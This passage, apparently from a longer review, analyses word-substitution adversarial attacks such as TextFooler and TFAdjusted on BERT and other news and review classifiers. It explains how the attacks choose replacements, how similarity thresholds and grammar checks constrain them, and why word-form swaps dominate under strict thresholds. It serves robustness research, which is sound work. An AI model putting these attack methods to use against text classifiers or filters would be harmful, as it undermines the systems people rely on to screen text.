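| she __ | no | original | yes | no | no |
| they __ | original | no | yes | no | no |

Each position has four possible replacements, which makes 20 swaps. Only three are grammatical, and all three change the meaning. "She gave" and "they gave" move the action into the past, and "she is given" makes her the recipient. The count would be the same if the "she gives" row had started with "she gave", because "she gives" would then be its only grammatical swap.

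These 20 swaps are an illustration, not an estimate of how often swaps fail in real text. The table weights every position equally, but a news report may have many past-tense verbs in main clauses and few infinitives. The result also depends on the verb. A regular verb such as "watch" has only four forms, because "watched" is both its past tense and its past participle. That leaves 15 swaps, of which three are grammatical.

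"Give" is also unusual in accepting the passive so easily. "She is giving advice" can become "She is given advice", but "She is writing a book" cannot become "She is written a book". So for many verbs, the swap in the third row fails in a full sentence. However, a few contexts allow forms that the table rules out, such as "she give" in "they insist that she give a speech".

### Changes that leave the sentence grammatical

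The safest inflectional change is usually to a noun's number, when no other word restricts it. "Skip the film" can become "Skip the films" because "the" goes with both and the verb doesn't have to agree with "film". Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2018), in *The CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2018 Shared Task*, give the similar example of "We saw the dog", where "dogs" would fit equally well. A subject can also change number with most past-tense verbs. "The film ended" can become "The films ended", but "The film is over" cannot become "The films is over".

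The tense of a main clause can often change without breaking the sentence, as in "they give" and "they gave". But the other words have to allow the new tense. "She gives it to me" is grammatical, but adding "yesterday" makes it wrong. Adjectives don't agree with nouns in English, so "a great film" can become "a greater film", but "greater than" cannot become "great than".

Some derivations change a word's part of speech, but prefixes usually don't. In *TextFlint*, a toolkit for testing language models, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) include a change that swaps one prefix for another. They recommend it especially for testing part-of-speech taggers, because the correct tags should stay the same. They list a few exceptions, such as "danger" to "endanger", which turns a noun into a verb. The drawback of prefixes is that they change the meaning. For example, "an abnormal day" is as grammatical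 as "a normal day" but means the opposite.

Suffixes more often preserve the general meaning but break the grammar, as in "a normally day". However, some suffixes turn a noun into another noun, and these derivations are more likely to fit the sentence.

An attack can also keep a sentence grammatical by changing several words together. Gui and colleagues change the tense of "He is studying NLP" (natural language processing) by replacing both parts of the verb, which gives "He has studied NLP". Either replacement alone would make the sentence ungrammatical, because "He has studying NLP" has the wrong form after "has" and "He is studied NLP" is a passive with an object it cannot take.

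This is a problem for attacks that change one word at a time. Morris and colleagues apply TFAdjusted's constraints at every step of its search. If the grammar check catches "He has studying NLP", the attack rejects it and cannot go on to "He has studied NLP". Similarly, "When are the suspended teams scheduled to return?" is correct in every variety of English, but an American reader would reject the sentence after either change alone. Checking each step therefore excludes some grammatical sentences as well as ungrammatical ones.

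### When nouns and verbs can replace each other

Chiang and Lee show two texts that TFAdjusted altered to fool a BERT classifier. Both come from AG-News, a collection of news items that the classifier sorts into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They used the first and last successful attacks in a dataset that other researchers published, to avoid picking examples that suited their argument.

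The first text is about a referendum in Venezuela. TFAdjusted changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted", and "turmoil in world oil market" to "turmoil in world oil marketed". Both changes are ungrammatical. In the headline, "prepares for" needs a noun such as "vote" after it, and "voted" is a verb form. AG-News runs the headline into the first sentence without a full stop, so a reader might try to join "Voted" to the next word, "Supporters", but that makes no sense either. In the second phrase, "world oil" describes the noun "market". With "marketed", the phrase sounds as if it should continue, perhaps with "abroad", but the sentence ends there.

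In the second text, the European Commission plans to lift sanctions on American goods. TFAdjusted changed "export tax subsidies" to "export taxation subsidies", which is a little unusual but grammatical because "tax" and "taxation" are both nouns that can describe "subsidies". The other change replaced "goods" with a different word, "wares", and is also grammatical.

TFAdjusted's part-of-speech constraint did not block the errors in the Venezuelan text because it has an exception that lets nouns and verbs replace each other. This exception does little harm when the new word can be either, as "vote" and "return" can. But the constraint also accepts "voted" in place of the noun "vote", which is ungrammatical because "voted" is only a verb form.

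Removing the exception should block "Recall Voted" and "oil marketed" if the tagger labels the words correctly. It would not block errors like "to returned", where the original word and its replacement are both verbs. MORPHEUS has no such exception and still produces these errors.

A stricter constraint could require the same Penn Treebank tag, not just the same part of speech. This would block "to returned", because "return" is a base form and "returned" is not. But it would also block almost every other change of inflection, including harmless ones such as "film" to "films". The changes it still allowed would mainly be derivations that keep the same tag, such as "tax" to "taxation". Part-of-speech constraints are therefore a poor way to separate good inflectional changes from bad ones.

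### The evidence that most swaps are ungrammatical

Chiang and Lee state several times that morphological substitutions are "mostly ungrammatical". They first say this about PWWS, a synonym attack that takes its replacements from WordNet. Their software classified 1,026 of its swaps on AG-News as morphological, but they did not have anyone judge the grammar of each swap. Their comments on TFAdjusted come from browsing its output. In the appendix they support the general claim with the Venezuelan text, in which both morphological swaps are errors, but the only morphological swap in the other text, "taxation", is not an error.

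They also argue from grammar. For a separate experiment, they wrote rules for changing verbs that they say will always make a correct sentence ungrammatical. One rule removes the "-s" from third-person verbs, and another turns past-tense verbs into "-ing" forms. These rules usually cause errors, but not always. One of the three examples they print changes "company misses analysts' expectations" to "company miss analysts' expectations", which is acceptable in British English because "company" can take a plural verb there.

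A larger study of human readers does not settle the question. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from nine word-based attacks. Participants saw some originals beside their altered versions and said whether the changes had introduced grammatical errors. But the study reports results by attack, not by type of swap, and the nine attacks did not include MORPHEUS or TFAdjusted.

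The closest thing to a count comes from a competition unrelated to attacks, run by Cotterell and colleagues. Programs had to fill a blank in a real sentence with the right form of a given lemma. For "The ___ are barking" and the lemma "dog", the answer is "dogs". The English test had 993 blanks. For each one, an annotator marked every inflected form of the lemma that was grammatically plausible, even if it changed the meaning.

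The organisers included a baseline that always filled the blank with the lemma. This matched the original word in 68.08% of the English blanks. In the other 31.92%, the baseline in effect made a morphological substitution, such as "give" for "gave".

The published scores put a ceiling on how often these substitutions worked. Among the entries for the smallest training set, including the baseline, the best English score was 74.02% when any plausible form counted as correct. The baseline's own score can't have been higher than that. The lemma was therefore an acceptable replacement in at most 74.02 − 68.08 = 5.94% of all the blanks. As a share of the blanks where it replaced a different form, that is

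5.94 / 31.92 = 18.6%

According to the annotator, at least 81% of these substitutions were ungrammatical. That figure is close to the one for "give", where 17 of 20 swaps failed, but the two measure different things.

Programs that used the context did better. The strongest English entry matched the original word in 77.84% of the blanks and gave a plausible form, including the original, in 86.81%. When it chose a different form, the result was acceptable about 40% of the time (8.97 out of 22.16 percentage points), even though the program was designed to find a fitting form. Some of the failures may have been misspelled forms, which an attack using a dictionary would avoid.

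These figures support Chiang and Lee's claim for one common kind of swap, replacing an inflected form with its lemma. They do not cover swaps in the other direction, such as "dog" to "dogs", or derivations, and they rest on one annotator's judgements.

They also don't give an error rate for any particular attack, because attacks don't choose forms at random. MORPHEUS searches for the most damaging forms, and TFAdjusted rejects those that its grammar checker flags. To get a rate for TFAdjusted, someone would have to judge the substitutions it actually makes. This would be a fairly small job, since the published attacks on the BERT news classifier contain only 530 morphological substitutions.

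## Tightening the constraints on a synonym attack

TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler, an attack that Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler replaces words with near neighbours from an embedding space, and it fooled BERT on most of the texts tested. Morris and colleagues found that many of these successes changed the meaning or the grammar of the text. To make TFAdjusted, they raised the similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the altered texts kept their meaning, and they added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

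### How TextFooler chooses its replacements

TextFooler first measures how much each word matters to the classifier by deleting each one in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and deleting "recommend" lowers this to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.35. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new label. TextFooler then removes stopwords and sorts the remaining words by importance.

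For each word in this order, TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding space and keeps those whose cosine similarity to the original is high enough and whose part of speech fits. It puts each candidate into the text and compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns text into a vector. It discards candidates below the sentence-similarity threshold. If any remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one among them with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

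One review that Jin and colleagues attacked was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which flipped the label. The new sentence is grammatical and means much the same.

In one of the worse outputs, "Their computer animated faces are very expressive" became "their computer animated face are very affective". The morphological substitution of "face" for "faces" breaks agreement with "are". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that grammatical errors are frequent and leave a filter for them to future work.

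### The original thresholds

The TextFooler paper gives a word similarity threshold of 0.7. TextAttack's developers, however, concluded from the released code and their own tests that the real value is 0.5, and they use that in their version.

A candidate meets the sentence threshold in the released code if 1 − θ is at least 0.5, where θ is the angle in radians between the two sentence vectors. The usual formula for angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, and TextAttack's developers say the code omits the division by mistake. The code therefore allows angles up to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.878). Dividing by π would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees (a cosine of 0) at the same cutoff, so the omission made the constraint much stricter.

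Two details of the TextAttack version weaken the sentence constraint. First, TextAttack compares windows of 15 words around the swapped word and skips the check if the text is shorter than the window. A ten-word review such as "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" would get no sentence check. Second, it compares each new version with the one before the latest swap, not with the original, so a text with many swaps can differ from the original by more than the threshold allows.

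### Ratings of meaning

Jin and colleagues had people rate altered texts as "similar" (1), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0) to the originals. The average score was 0.91 for MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, and 0.86 for SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI.

Morris and colleagues think this question is too lenient, because two texts that share most of their words can look similar even when they mean different things. They showed people the texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten crowdworkers rated each of 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum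 of 4 ("agree").

Some of TextFooler's swaps clearly deserve low ratings. In one review it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turns a criticism into faint praise. In another it changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher conclusion by asking people to rate one swap at a time. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47 when raters saw the surrounding words. Only 24% scored above 5, or "somewhat agree". Most altered texts contain several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If each swap has an independent 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Given how many words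 TextFooler changes, they estimate that about 4% of its successful examples preserve the meaning. Swaps in the same text are not independent, but they expect the true share to be even lower.

### Setting the new thresholds

Morris and colleagues set the word threshold first. They showed people pairs of words without any context and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the cosine between the two words and chose a threshold of 0.9. With this fixed, they generated altered texts at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning.

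| Constraint | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | At least 0.5 | At least 0.9 |
| Sentence similarity | At least 0.878 | At least 0.98 |
| Grammar | Part of speech | Part of speech, and no new errors according to LanguageTool |

As angles, the word threshold went from 60 degrees to 26, and the sentence threshold from 29 degrees to 11. But the two sentence thresholds may not be on the same scale. According to the paper's appendix, the survey that produced 0.98 used a sentence encoder based on BERT, while the notes that Morris and colleagues published with their code describe the threshold as a USE similarity. Two encoders can give the same pair of texts different scores, so anyone who reuses the 0.98 threshold needs to know which encoder their version loads. TFAdjusted comes as a separate file, not as one of TextAttack's named recipes, and Morris and colleagues tested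 it with TextAttack version 0.2.10.

Hauser and colleagues object to setting thresholds by average ratings because this excludes every acceptable swap that scores below them. In their data, people were more likely to accept a swap as either similarity measure rose, but some swaps below the new thresholds were still acceptable. A model that fails on one of those swaps has a real weakness that TFAdjusted cannot find. The ratings used to compute the average were also quite divided. At the 0.98 threshold, an average of only 5.6 of the ten raters chose the most common answer for each text.

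### Results on five datasets

Morris and colleagues compared the two attacks on BERT classifiers for five datasets. They collected ratings of meaning only for the three review datasets, which include IMDB (long film reviews) and Yelp (reviews of restaurants and other businesses).

| Measure | Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
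| | TFAdjusted | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5) | TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| | TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Texts with new grammatical errors (%) | TextFooler | 52.8 | 61.2 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 20.1 |
| | TFAdjusted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings of meaning rose to about 4, although Yelp fell slightly short. The success rate dropped by between 71 and 88 percentage points.

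The error rate is 0% because TFAdjusted rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error, and Morris and colleagues then used LanguageTool to count the errors in the remaining texts. The result would have been 0% even if LanguageTool could recognise only one kind of mistake. The headline "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted" is a TFAdjusted output, so it passed this check. Morris and colleagues also note that MR is hard for a rule-based checker to parse because its text is in lower case and already split into tokens.

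The ratings of meaning are better evidence than the automatic filter's results because they came from people. People also found it harder to tell TFAdjusted's film reviews from unaltered ones.

The TextFooler success rates for the three review datasets seem to come from Jin and colleagues' original runs. BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 86.0% to 11.5% in those runs, which gives a success rate of (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%. The same calculation gives the figures for IMDB and Yelp. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's settings in TextAttack, the success rate on MR was 91.1%, so the drop is large either way.

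Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) found a similar drop in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, where they ran both attacks on BERT through TextAttack. TextFooler succeeded on 99% of IMDB reviews, 81% of AG-News items and 96% of the short film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. TFAdjusted succeeded on 11%, 5% and 5%, respectively.

At such low success rates, collecting examples takes many texts and a lot of computing time. At 5%, a tester needs about 20,000 correctly classified texts to get 1,000 successful examples. On SST-2, Yoo and colleagues got only about 80 successes from 1,700 texts, too few for their experiments. Attacking 5,000 IMDB reviews with TFAdjusted took them up to 44 hours, or about 32 seconds per review.

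### What each constraint contributes

Morris and colleagues ran an ablation, in which they removed one constraint at a time and reran TFAdjusted, to find out which constraint lowered the success rate most. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Word similarity | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
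| Sentence similarity | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |

(The paper gives TFAdjusted's rate on MultiNLI as 14.8% in its main results and 14.3% here.)

Removing the word threshold had by far the largest effect, raising the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. That increase overstates the effect of raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, because the ablation removed the threshold instead of returning it to 0.5.

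Removing the grammar check made little difference. Success on MR rose only to 11.6%, and no dataset gained more than 1.8 points. Perhaps few of the remaining candidates were ungrammatical because the similarity thresholds had already excluded most bad replacements. LanguageTool may instead have missed many ungrammatical candidates, so the attack could use them with or without the check.

The ablation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but other evidence favours the second. Many of the swaps that pass TFAdjusted's thresholds are changes of word form, which usually make the sentence ungrammatical. Chiang and Lee also tested LanguageTool by applying their verb-changing rules to 1,039 AG-News texts in which it had found no errors. The rules changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. Because this test used deliberately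 damaged verbs in news items rather than TFAdjusted's candidates on the five datasets, it doesn't show how many errors LanguageTool missed in the ablation.

The success rate is also a poor measure of how many candidates a constraint rejects, because it is calculated over texts, and each text may have many candidates. If LanguageTool rejects one replacement, the attack can often succeed with another, so the checker could reject many candidates while barely changing the rate. A tester can log how many candidates each constraint rejects, and have someone judge a sample of those that passed to see whether they are grammatical.

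The checker's small effect was also measured only with strict similarity thresholds already in place. TextFooler's looser thresholds let through many errors that LanguageTool detects, as the table of results shows, so adding only the checker to TextFooler might lower its success rate considerably. Morris and colleagues do not report that experiment.

### Comparing search methods fairly

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, with rates of 95.8% and 70.0% on SNLI, for example. The two attacks differed in their constraints as well as their search methods, so these rates don't by themselves show that TextFooler's greedy search is better than a genetic algorithm. According to Morris and colleagues, GeneticAttack required a word similarity of 0.75 and TextFooler only 0.5, so TextFooler had more replacements to choose from.

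To separate the two effects, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under both sets of constraints, attacking the same BERT classifier on 1,000 MR reviews.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

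The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of constraints, the opposite of what the original comparison suggested. Its success rate was 3.9 points higher under TextFooler's constraints and 1.4 points higher under TFAdjusted's, but it used far more queries. Switching between the two sets of constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 points.

TFAdjusted's success rate could be low because few acceptable adversarial examples exist or because the search misses them. In the table, the genetic search used about 160 times as many queries as the greedy search but found examples for only 1.4% more of the reviews. A weak search is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low rate, although neither method tries every combination.

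The choice of search method can matter much more when the constraints allow more replacements. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared ten search variants, each with three sources of replacement words and matching constraints. Against BERT on MR, attack success rates ranged from 17.0% to 21.8% when replacements came from counter-fitted embeddings under strict thresholds. With HowNet, a database that describes words by their components of meaning, they ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%. The small gap between greedy and genetic search under TFAdjusted's constraints may therefore not hold for another attack.

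Beam search, which keeps several of the best altered texts at each step, was more efficient than the genetic algorithm. With the counter-fitted embeddings, both methods succeeded on 21.8% of the reviews, but beam search used an average of 175 queries for each success, while the genetic algorithm used 516.

Because published attacks differ in their constraints, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing its recipes directly. To compare search methods fairly, researchers should keep the replacement words, thresholds and other constraints the same and report the number of queries. To compare constraints fairly, they should keep the search method the same. The drop from 91.1% to 10.6% on MR is a fair comparison of constraints because both runs used greedy search on the same model.

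## Why strict similarity thresholds leave mostly word-form changes

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints to create TFAdjusted, which changed both the attack's success rate and the kind of words it swaps in. On a BERT news classifier, morphological substitutions made up 5% of TextFooler's swaps and 43% of TFAdjusted's. Chiang and Lee attribute the increase to the similarity measures, which tend to score another form of a word higher than a true synonym. A strict threshold therefore removes a larger share of synonyms than of word forms.

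### How Chiang and Lee sorted the swaps

Chiang and Lee used altered news items that Yoo and colleagues had published. For each word that an attack had replaced, their program put the replacement into one of five groups:

- Morphological: a form of the original word, according to LemmInflect and NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language.
- Matched-sense synonym: a WordNet synonym of the word in the sense it has in this sentence. NLTK guesses the sense automatically.
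- Mismatched-sense synonym: a WordNet synonym of the word in some other sense.
- Antonym: an opposite, according to WordNet.
- Other: anything else.

If the word replaced is "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", then "recommends" is morphological, "commend" is a matched-sense synonym and "urge" is a mismatched one. The program checks the groups in the order above, so a word that fits two groups goes into the earlier one. For example, "taxation" in place of "tax" counts as morphological, although the two words can mean the same thing.

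The morphological counts are more consistent than the synonym counts. Chiang and Lee also sorted 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, a WordNet-based attack. Morphological substitutions are just under 4% of these in both the main text and the appendix, but the number of matched-sense synonyms is 5,398 in the main text and 4,319 in the appendix. The appendix also lists 1,788 swaps as "other". That group should be empty because PWWS uses only WordNet synonyms, so the sorting program must fail to recognise some of them.

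### What the attack has to choose from

Chiang and Lee next looked at the candidates available before any constraint applies. For each word that TextFooler had changed, they listed the 30 nearest words in the counter-fitted embedding space. For comparison, they took BERT's top 30 predictions for the word, once with the word hidden and once with it visible. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

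| Source of candidates | Matched-sense synonyms | Mismatched-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Word forms | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The embedding list has the most synonyms of the three, but still contains seven times as many word forms as matched-sense synonyms. An average of 0.22 means at least 78% of the lists had no matched-sense synonym, so for most words the attack could not have made a proper synonym swap, whatever its thresholds.

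For the news headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", the candidates for "Sets" include "Defines", "Determines" and "Set", but also "Betting", "Gambling" and "Toys". This kind of embedding has a single vector for all senses of "sets", so words related to games and gambling appear even when the sentence is about spaceflight.

A similarity threshold should remove words like "Toys" and keep the good replacements. Jin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a lower threshold gives more varied candidates but a less similar sentence. This assumes that the best replacements have the highest similarity.

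### Word similarity ranks forms above synonyms

Chiang and Lee tested that assumption with a simple detector that accepts a replacement as a matched-sense synonym if its cosine similarity with the original word is above a threshold. Precision is the share of accepted words that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of matched-sense synonyms that the detector accepts. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) combines the results for every threshold into one score, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

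Each test mixed the matched-sense synonyms with one other type of word.

| Type mixed with the matched-sense synonyms | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Word forms | 0.433 |

Word similarity works well for rejecting antonyms and random words but poorly for rejecting synonyms in the wrong sense. For rejecting word forms, it scores below 0.5, which Chiang and Lee give as the score for random guessing. They conclude that word forms have higher cosine similarity to the original word than matched-sense synonyms do.

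The benchmark of 0.5 assumes that synonyms and word forms are equally common, because random guessing gives a score equal to the share of synonyms. If every word form ranked above every synonym, the score would be 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, for large groups of equal size. A score of 0.433 therefore suggests a moderate tendency for word forms to rank above synonyms, with many synonyms still ranking above many word forms.

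Even a moderate tendency for word forms to have higher cosines than synonyms makes word-form changes a larger share of the substitutions that pass a strict threshold. Suppose a word has two other forms with cosines of 0.95 and 0.92, and two synonyms with cosines of 0.91 and 0.75 (these numbers are invented). All four pass TextFooler's threshold of 0.5, but only the two forms and one synonym pass TFAdjusted's threshold of 0.9.

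Hauser and colleagues found that people's ratings rise with similarity. This does not contradict Chiang and Lee, because the raters judged only meaning, which a change from "vote" to "voted" largely preserves. Morris and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 from ratings of word pairs shown without a sentence, so the raters had no grammar to judge. Most pairs of word forms would score highly under this method, so it was unlikely to produce a threshold that excludes them.

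### Why a word's forms lie close together

Embeddings reflect context. "Film" and "films" both appear near "director", "cast" and "watch", so they get similar vectors. The grammatical difference between them shows up only in a few nearby words, such as "a" or "these", and has less influence on the vectors.

*Morph-fitting* (Vulić, Mrkšić and colleagues, 2017) lists the nearest neighbours of some English words in vectors trained on Wikipedia. For "slow", the top five are "fast", "slowness", "slower", "slowed" and "slowing". "Fast" is the opposite of "slow", and the other four are its inflections or derivations.

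The amount of context used in training also affects which words become neighbours. *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models* (2019) compared embeddings trained on windows of 1 to 15 words around each word. As the window grew, nouns, verbs and adjectives had fewer neighbours with the same part of speech. A wide window captures a text's topic better than a word's grammatical position, which helps explain how the verb "voted" can be a near neighbour of the noun "vote".

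TextFooler and TFAdjusted use counter-fitted vectors, and counter-fitting gives word forms a further advantage. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) start from ordinary vectors and minimise the sum of three penalties, each of which uses the distance d = 1 − cos between two vectors.

- An antonym pair incurs a penalty if its distance is less than 1, which pushes the vectors towards a right angle.
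- A synonym pair incurs a penalty for any distance above 0, which pulls the vectors together.
- A pair of words that started out close together incurs a penalty if the two move further apart. "Close" here means a distance of up to 0.2, or a cosine of at least 0.8.

This procedure does not push "film" and "films" apart, because they are not antonyms. If they start out close, the last penalty keeps them close. The antonyms that used to rank alongside such word forms among the nearest neighbours move away. Before counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of "east" were "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". Afterwards, Mrkšić and colleagues list "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

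This suited the purpose of the vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues were building dialogue systems that had to recognise different ways of naming the same thing, and they mention "moderate" and "moderately" as a pair that such a system should connect. A restaurant finder can treat the two words alike without harm, but an attack that swaps one for the other will often produce an ungrammatical sentence.

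Some word forms may have entered the training data as synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues took their synonym pairs from those labelled equivalent in the Paraphrase Database, a large, automatically built collection of phrases with similar meanings. Pavlick, Bos and colleagues, who produced these labels, report in *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing* that their annotators judged "is playing" and "play" equivalent. Counter-fitting used only single words, so it did not include that pair, but the example suggests that the annotators did not treat a difference in inflection as a difference in meaning.

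The source of the pairs also affects two of the scores in the AUPR table. Counter-fitting pushed WordNet's antonyms apart, and Chiang and Lee then tested the vectors on WordNet's antonyms, so the score of 0.980 mainly confirms that the adjustment worked. Counter-fitting did not use WordNet's synonyms. Some of the matched-sense synonyms may have low cosines because the Paraphrase Database did not list them, which would lower the score of 0.433. A space adjusted with WordNet's synonyms might rank them higher, although nothing in that adjustment would move word forms away from the original word.

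### Sentence similarity favours them too

Chiang and Lee tested how the sentence threshold affects each type of swap. In each news item, they replaced one to ten of the words at the positions TextFooler had changed, using only one type of replacement at a time: matched-sense synonyms, mismatched-sense synonyms, word forms, antonyms, random common words or random rare words. They then compared each version with the original using USE, TextFooler's sentence encoder, in the usual 15-word window.

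Word forms had the highest average similarity of the six kinds of replacement. Synonyms scored about the same whether or not they matched the word's sense, and antonyms scored only slightly lower. Even random common words mostly scored above about 0.80, not far below the thresholds of around 0.85 that many attacks use. The scores for individual swaps overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the valid replacements from the others.

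One reason is that most of the text stays the same. A single swap leaves 14 of the 15 words in the window unchanged. The similarities were even higher when Chiang and Lee compared whole news items instead of windows.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a more recent sentence encoder. In a long sentence about grants, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raises the cosine to 0.98. An attack that used SONAR with TFAdjusted's threshold of 0.98 would reject the harmless change and could accept the negation. This is only one pair of sentences, but it shows that the score can be very high even when the meaning is reversed.

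Chiang and Lee repeated their test with four other encoders. Two were small models, based on DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, trained on human ratings of sentence similarity. On average they separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, but the DistilBERT model still had trouble distinguishing right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. The other two were general-purpose encoders that ranked highly at the time. The smaller, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, was trained on a billion pairs of texts and gave nearly the same pattern as USE. The larger, all-mpnet-base-v2, was no better at filtering out invalid swaps.

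### The change in the mix of swaps

Chiang and Lee's counts for the BERT news classifier show how the mix of swaps changes from TextFooler to TFAdjusted. The candidate column below gives the makeup of the average counter-fitted list of 30 words as percentages. The last column gives the fall in the number of swaps from the first attack to the second.

| Type | Candidates | TextFooler swaps | TFAdjusted swaps | Fall |
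|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 0.7% | 399 (0.8%) | 53 (4.3%) | 86.7% |
| Mismatched-sense synonym | 3.4% | 1,632 (3.3%) | 118 (9.6%) | 92.8% |
| Morphological | 5.2% | 2,471 (5.0%) | 530 (43.2%) | 78.6% |
| Other | 90.7% | 45,008 (90.9%) | 526 (42.9%) | 98.8% |
| All | 100% | 49,510 | 1,227 | 97.5% |

TextFooler's swaps have almost the same mix of types as its candidate list, so its loose constraints and its search evidently do little to favour one type over another. It mostly swaps in "other" words because most of its candidates are "other" words.

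Under TFAdjusted, every type of substitution became rarer, but word-form changes fell the least. They became the largest group, with four more substitutions than "other", though they were still less than half of the total. Excluding "other", their share rose from 55% to 76%.

Most of the increase comes from the sharp drop in the "other" group, which also raised the share of matched-sense synonyms from 0.8% to 4.3%. The bias towards word forms over synonyms accounts for less of it. TextFooler made about six morphological swaps for each matched-sense synonym, and TFAdjusted made ten. The strict constraints did much of what Morris and colleagues wanted by removing words like "Toys", but there were few real synonyms to replace them.

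The percentages in the last column are not survival rates, because Yoo and colleagues ran the two attacks separately and the counts cover only the swaps in successful texts. TextFooler succeeded on 5,885 news items and TFAdjusted on a few hundred, and those few hundred may be unusual. The attacks also choose among the candidates that pass the constraints, so a type of swap can become rarer because it fools the model less often rather than because a constraint rejects it. Applying the thresholds one at a time to a fixed set of candidates and counting what remains would measure their effect directly.

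TFAdjusted's grammar checker should reject more word-form changes than synonym swaps, so word-form changes probably make up a smaller share of its substitutions than they would with the thresholds alone. But the checker misses many wrong verb forms, which is why so many word-form changes still get through.

The counts are similar for the CNN and the LSTM, which are older kinds of neural network, and for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more training.

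| Classifier | Morphological, TextFooler | Morphological, TFAdjusted | Other, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.1% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| LSTM | 4.1% | 38.9% | 45.7% |
| BERT | 5.0% | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| RoBERTa | 4.6% | 41.5% | 44.5% |

Of the four models, only BERT has more word forms than "other" words. The agreement between such different models suggests that the mix depends mainly on the attack. The result may not hold elsewhere, because all four classifiers sorted the same news items and were attacked using the same embedding space.

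### Which threshold matters more

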